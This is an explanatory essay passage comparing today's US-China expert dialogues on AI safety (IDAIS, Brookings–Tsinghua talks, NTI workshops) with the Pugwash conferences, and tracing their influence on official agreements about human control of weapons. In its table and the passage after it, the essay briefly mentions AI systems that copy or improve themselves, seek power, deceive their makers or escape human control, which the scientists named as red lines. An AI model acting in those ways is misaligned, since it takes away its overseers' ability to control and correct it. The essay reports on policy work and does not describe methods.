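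The employees' letter did make a specific demand in words that rivals could accept, which an incident could not have done. If an AI system hacked a stranger's computer, people might call for fines, criminal charges or a ban on such tests. The employees asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". Amodei signed their letter and six weeks later used the phrase as his title. Altman repeated it within hours. The phrase suited them partly because it did not commit them to a pause, which Amodei still called "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay.

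## Has AI acquired anything like the Pugwash conferences?

AI has several partial counterparts to Pugwash. Senior Chinese and Western AI scientists have held five closed meetings since 2023 and published a joint statement after each one. A less public series of talks between American and Chinese security experts began in 2019 and looks more like what Pugwash became in the 1960s. People in both groups discussed ideas that the two governments later took up, but nobody has shown that the governments got the ideas from them.

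### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with a meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Most participants are academic scientists, and some are policy specialists. Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty others signed the 2025 IDAIS statement, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. About the same number of people attended the first Pugwash conference.

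The fifth and latest meeting ran from 17 to 19 April 2026 at the Royal Society in London. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises the series, hosted it with an AI governance group at Oxford University. An account from Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), names the hosts but not who paid. That omission is unfortunate because Eaton's money caused Pugwash so much trouble.

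The scientists at IDAIS publish their final text and the names of the signatories but keep the discussion private. Pugwash mostly gave up public declarations after its 1958 Vienna conference, whereas IDAIS combines the manifesto and the conference in one event. The public text gets attention, but a scientist who has to sign it on the third day may be less willing to try out an awkward compromise on the second.

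The table draws on the London text, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Venice text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, and, for Shanghai, an article on the Chinese portal NetEase.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Global action on AI safety, with a third of AI research budgets going to safety |
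| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof from developers that systems will not cross red lines, and research on independent verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety evaluations before release, including by third parties |
| London, April 2026 | Joint work by governments against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks |

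The early texts were mostly about AI systems escaping human control, but in London the scientists concentrated on people misusing AI. They predicted that within a year criminals or terrorists with very few resources would have some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. They wanted governments and developers to agree on a level of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, and to put this in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted countries to share threat information and make checks on synthetic DNA orders compulsory. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

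Pugwash narrowed its aims in a similar way when it moved from abolishing war to limiting particular weapons. A terrorist with a powerful AI model threatens Washington and Beijing equally, so their officials can discuss that threat without conceding anything about the race between them. The London signatories did still mention loss of control, as one of the broader risks that cyberattacks should warn people about.

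### Quieter talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began talks on AI in national security in October 2019 and had met nine times by February 2024. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the organisers' account published by Brookings, names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders. The teams met in neutral countries and kept the talks quiet, partly to help the two governments gain enough confidence to talk directly.

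This is Track II diplomacy of the kind Rabinowitch wanted from Pugwash. The participants know how governments work, and some have held senior government posts. Colin Kahl, who introduced a public event on the dialogue in January 2025, was an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration (Brookings, 2025).

At their ninth meeting, in Munich, the teams discussed six terms for a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They listed and compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than trying to write common ones, so that an American and a Chinese official who both promise "human control" can find out whether they mean the same thing.

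AI needs something like the Pugwash conferences, because experts can use the same term for different risks. A Chinese participant in several expert discussions wrote on Geopolitechs that the Americans mainly wanted to know whether China took "existential risks" seriously. The participant used the phrase to mean AI that helps people make or control nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whereas Hinton and Bengio usually use it to mean AI systems that nobody controls.

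Other groups hold similar talks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) mentions one between Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Drawing on evidence from Track II talks, the paper suggests that the two governments could begin to agree on which dangerous abilities to test for and where to set thresholds. Their tests currently differ, since Chinese evaluators look less at national security and more at politically sensitive content. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has held workshops with Chinese experts on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a nuclear state checks its own protection against accidental or unauthorised use. According to NTI (2026), participants wanted to cover emerging technologies more broadly and raise the talks to Track 1.5, where serving officials join the outside experts.

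Pugwash itself has come to AI through its work on nuclear weapons. Its most prominent work on AI is the Rome assembly of July 2026, which was much more like the Vienna conference of 1958 than like the closed workshops that made Pugwash known among diplomats.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The idea most likely to have passed from these talks to governments is "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time of the summit, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI.

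Seven months earlier, the organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had written that their participants agreed on almost exactly this point, that humans and not AI systems must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. A writer for China-US Focus credits Track II talks with laying "an important foundation" for direct talks between the governments.

But the American government wanted the promise anyway. In a June 2023 speech, well before the Lima summit, Sullivan said the White House would seek a global accord to keep a human in every decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* reports that the government later publicly asked Beijing for such a declaration. In November 2023, Breaking Defense reported signs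 that the Chinese were receptive to renouncing AI command of nuclear weapons.

The Brookings talks began in 2019, so they could have influenced both positions at an earlier stage, but nobody has published a document or recollection showing that they did. There are no witnesses like the two Americans who saw Millionshchikov change his mind. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* instead attributes the Lima statement to the official talks of May 2024.

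The unofficial talks may have helped in a smaller way, by easing Chinese suspicion. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly spent months refusing to discuss nuclear arms at all. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each government already meant to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, and that diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. If this is right, China was suspicious of the forum rather than the principle, and years of patient conversation about what "human control" means could plausibly have helped.

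It is also unclear how much the statement changed. CEPA's *China, the US and averting nuclear Gotterdammerung* records that Sullivan told reporters he was not suggesting anybody was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI, only that there was a long-term risk. The leaders might have made the statement without the Brookings talks, and both countries would probably have kept humans in charge without the statement, at least for now.

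### The governments start talking

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and made no concrete decisions, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations, saying that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese included foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to trade and politics. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years.

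The official talks restarted after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which was the main subject of the statement that Bengio, Yao and the others had signed in London a month before. The scientists and the officials probably shared this concern because both were reacting to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that its model Claude Mythos could find previously unknown security holes in software. MacCarthy and Schonander treat that announcement as the turning point.

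A second idea is slightly easier to trace. In an article on 12 May, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, made several proposals, including a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up such a channel. However, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Bessent as saying that the Americans had proposed it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for something similar the same week, and Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. Because the idea had so many possible sources, Xiao's article shows only that a well-placed Chinese expert already supported it.

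The September agreement also created a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" instead and puts the next round in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody had said who would staff it. By early December there was no public report that the formal November round had taken place.

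Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS had suggested extending the principle to other strategic weapons and working out the scope in Track II talks first. The only public account of the agreement so far is Bessent's, from a television interview. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

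### Access, trust and willing governments

To influence policy on missile defence, scientists seem to have needed access to leaders, repeated contact with people they trusted, and a government already inclined to agree. Today's AI forums meet these conditions unevenly.

| Forum | Access to leaders | Repeated contact | A government already inclined |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Some, through its best-known members | Five meetings in two and a half years | Both on misuse by criminals and terrorists, neither clearly on limits to AI itself |
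| Brookings–Tsinghua | Good under Biden, uncertain under Trump | At least nine meetings since 2019 | Both on human control of nuclear weapons |
| NTI's fail-safe workshops | Limited, since participants wanted officials to join | Workshops in 2024 and 2025 | The United States, which had reviewed its own safeguards |
| Pugwash, through the Rome assembly | Unproven in Washington and Beijing | One assembly, with another due within two years | Both on nuclear command, but not Washington on a slowdown |

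IDAIS has some access in China. On 24 July 2025, while the scientists were meeting in Shanghai, the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, received Hinton and others. But TMTPost describes them as guests of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, so that larger event may explain the access. In the West, Bengio has spoken to the Security Council, which is not the same as having influence with an American president. A core group keeps returning. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Yao signed the first three statements, and Hinton signed those from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

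The Brookings talks come closest to meeting all three conditions. Their main weakness is that the American team may have to rebuild its access to officials after each election. Kahl's experience was most useful while his former colleagues were in office. The Chinese experts, who work at a state university, do not face the same turnover.

None of the forums can supply the third condition. In a talk on possible first steps between the two countries on nuclear weapons, Bunn (2025) says officials need a decision from the top to give them "political cover" before they can make progress. Track II can offer ideas, which governments may accept or reject. In September 2026 Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. While he holds that view, trust between Yao and Bengio will not produce a treaty that slows AI development, though it might help with the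 incident channel that Trump's treasury secretary negotiated.

### Four differences from 1957

Getting Soviet and American physicists into one room was an achievement in 1957. American and Chinese AI scientists don't need a special conference to meet. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that researchers from the United States and China write more papers together than those from any other two countries. A new dialogue has to offer something that an ordinary conference does not, such as people who know how their armed forces use AI, or a joint position on policy.

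Several people at the first Pugwash conference had helped to build the atomic bomb, but companies now hold much of the important knowledge about AI. A professor who attends IDAIS may never have seen inside a leading company's unreleased model, and can't promise anything on the company's behalf. One partial remedy is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an openly published review of safety research. Its steering committee includes Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading Western AI companies set up.

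Verification is also harder for AI. The black boxes of 1962 would have measured tremors that governments could not hide from nearby instruments. To check that a human really controls nuclear launches, an inspector would need to see inside the system that each state guards most closely, and the state could change the software the day after the visit. For this reason, the Venice signatories wanted research on verification. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* also identifies verification as one of the safer subjects for joint work, because it doesn't have to make anyone's AI more dangerous.

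Critics of Pugwash worried mostly about propaganda, whereas today's critics worry that knowledge will leak, because a method for testing whether a model can write malicious software may also help someone build one that does. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and none of the 150 organisations that could use it to repair their systems was Chinese. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips.

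There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States defines alone, and that safety must not become an excuse to restrict open-source models. Nearly all Chinese models are open-source. The London signatories had a sound reason to recommend delaying the release of models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall such a model. But a Chinese official could easily read the recommendation as a plan to slow down Chinese companies. Yao and Zhang's signatures should give it some credibility in Beijing.

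### Useful contact or false comfort?

The best argument for unofficial talks is that they continue when governments stop speaking. Between the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and the Beijing summit of May 2026, IDAIS met in Venice, Shanghai and London. The Brookings group had earlier kept meeting through a pandemic and a change of president. When Trump and Xi decided to restart official talks, some people in both countries already knew each other and had spent years working on a shared vocabulary. Unofficial talks also cost little compared with almost anything else that might reduce the risk, so they can be worthwhile even if they rarely succeed.

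Governments can still use such talks for their own ends. Soviet delegates went to Pugwash with written instructions, and Chinese experts at state institutions may not speak entirely for themselves either. Roytburg observes that Xi's talk of keeping AI "under human control" makes Beijing appear to be the responsible party in the same week that it asks for looser controls on chips. MacCarthy and Schonander warn American officials against using risk talks to press China to give up open-source models, because Beijing would then treat every safety proposal as an attempt to hold it back.

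The more serious danger is false comfort, which the promises about human control could create. A general who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is technically involved in the decision. Neither the Lima statement nor Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement specifies how much time or information that person must have. Someone reading the headlines could conclude that the problem of AI and nuclear war is under control, when the two governments have agreed only on a principle that neither opposed.

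Unofficial experts could do useful work on these gaps. They could draft a list of incidents that should trigger a warning, or run an exercise to test whether a two-minute approval amounts to control. Xiao has proposed joint exercises on AI risks. Neither government would have to admit that it had considered the experts' answers, and officials would have something specific to accept or reject, which they lacked in Geneva in 2024.
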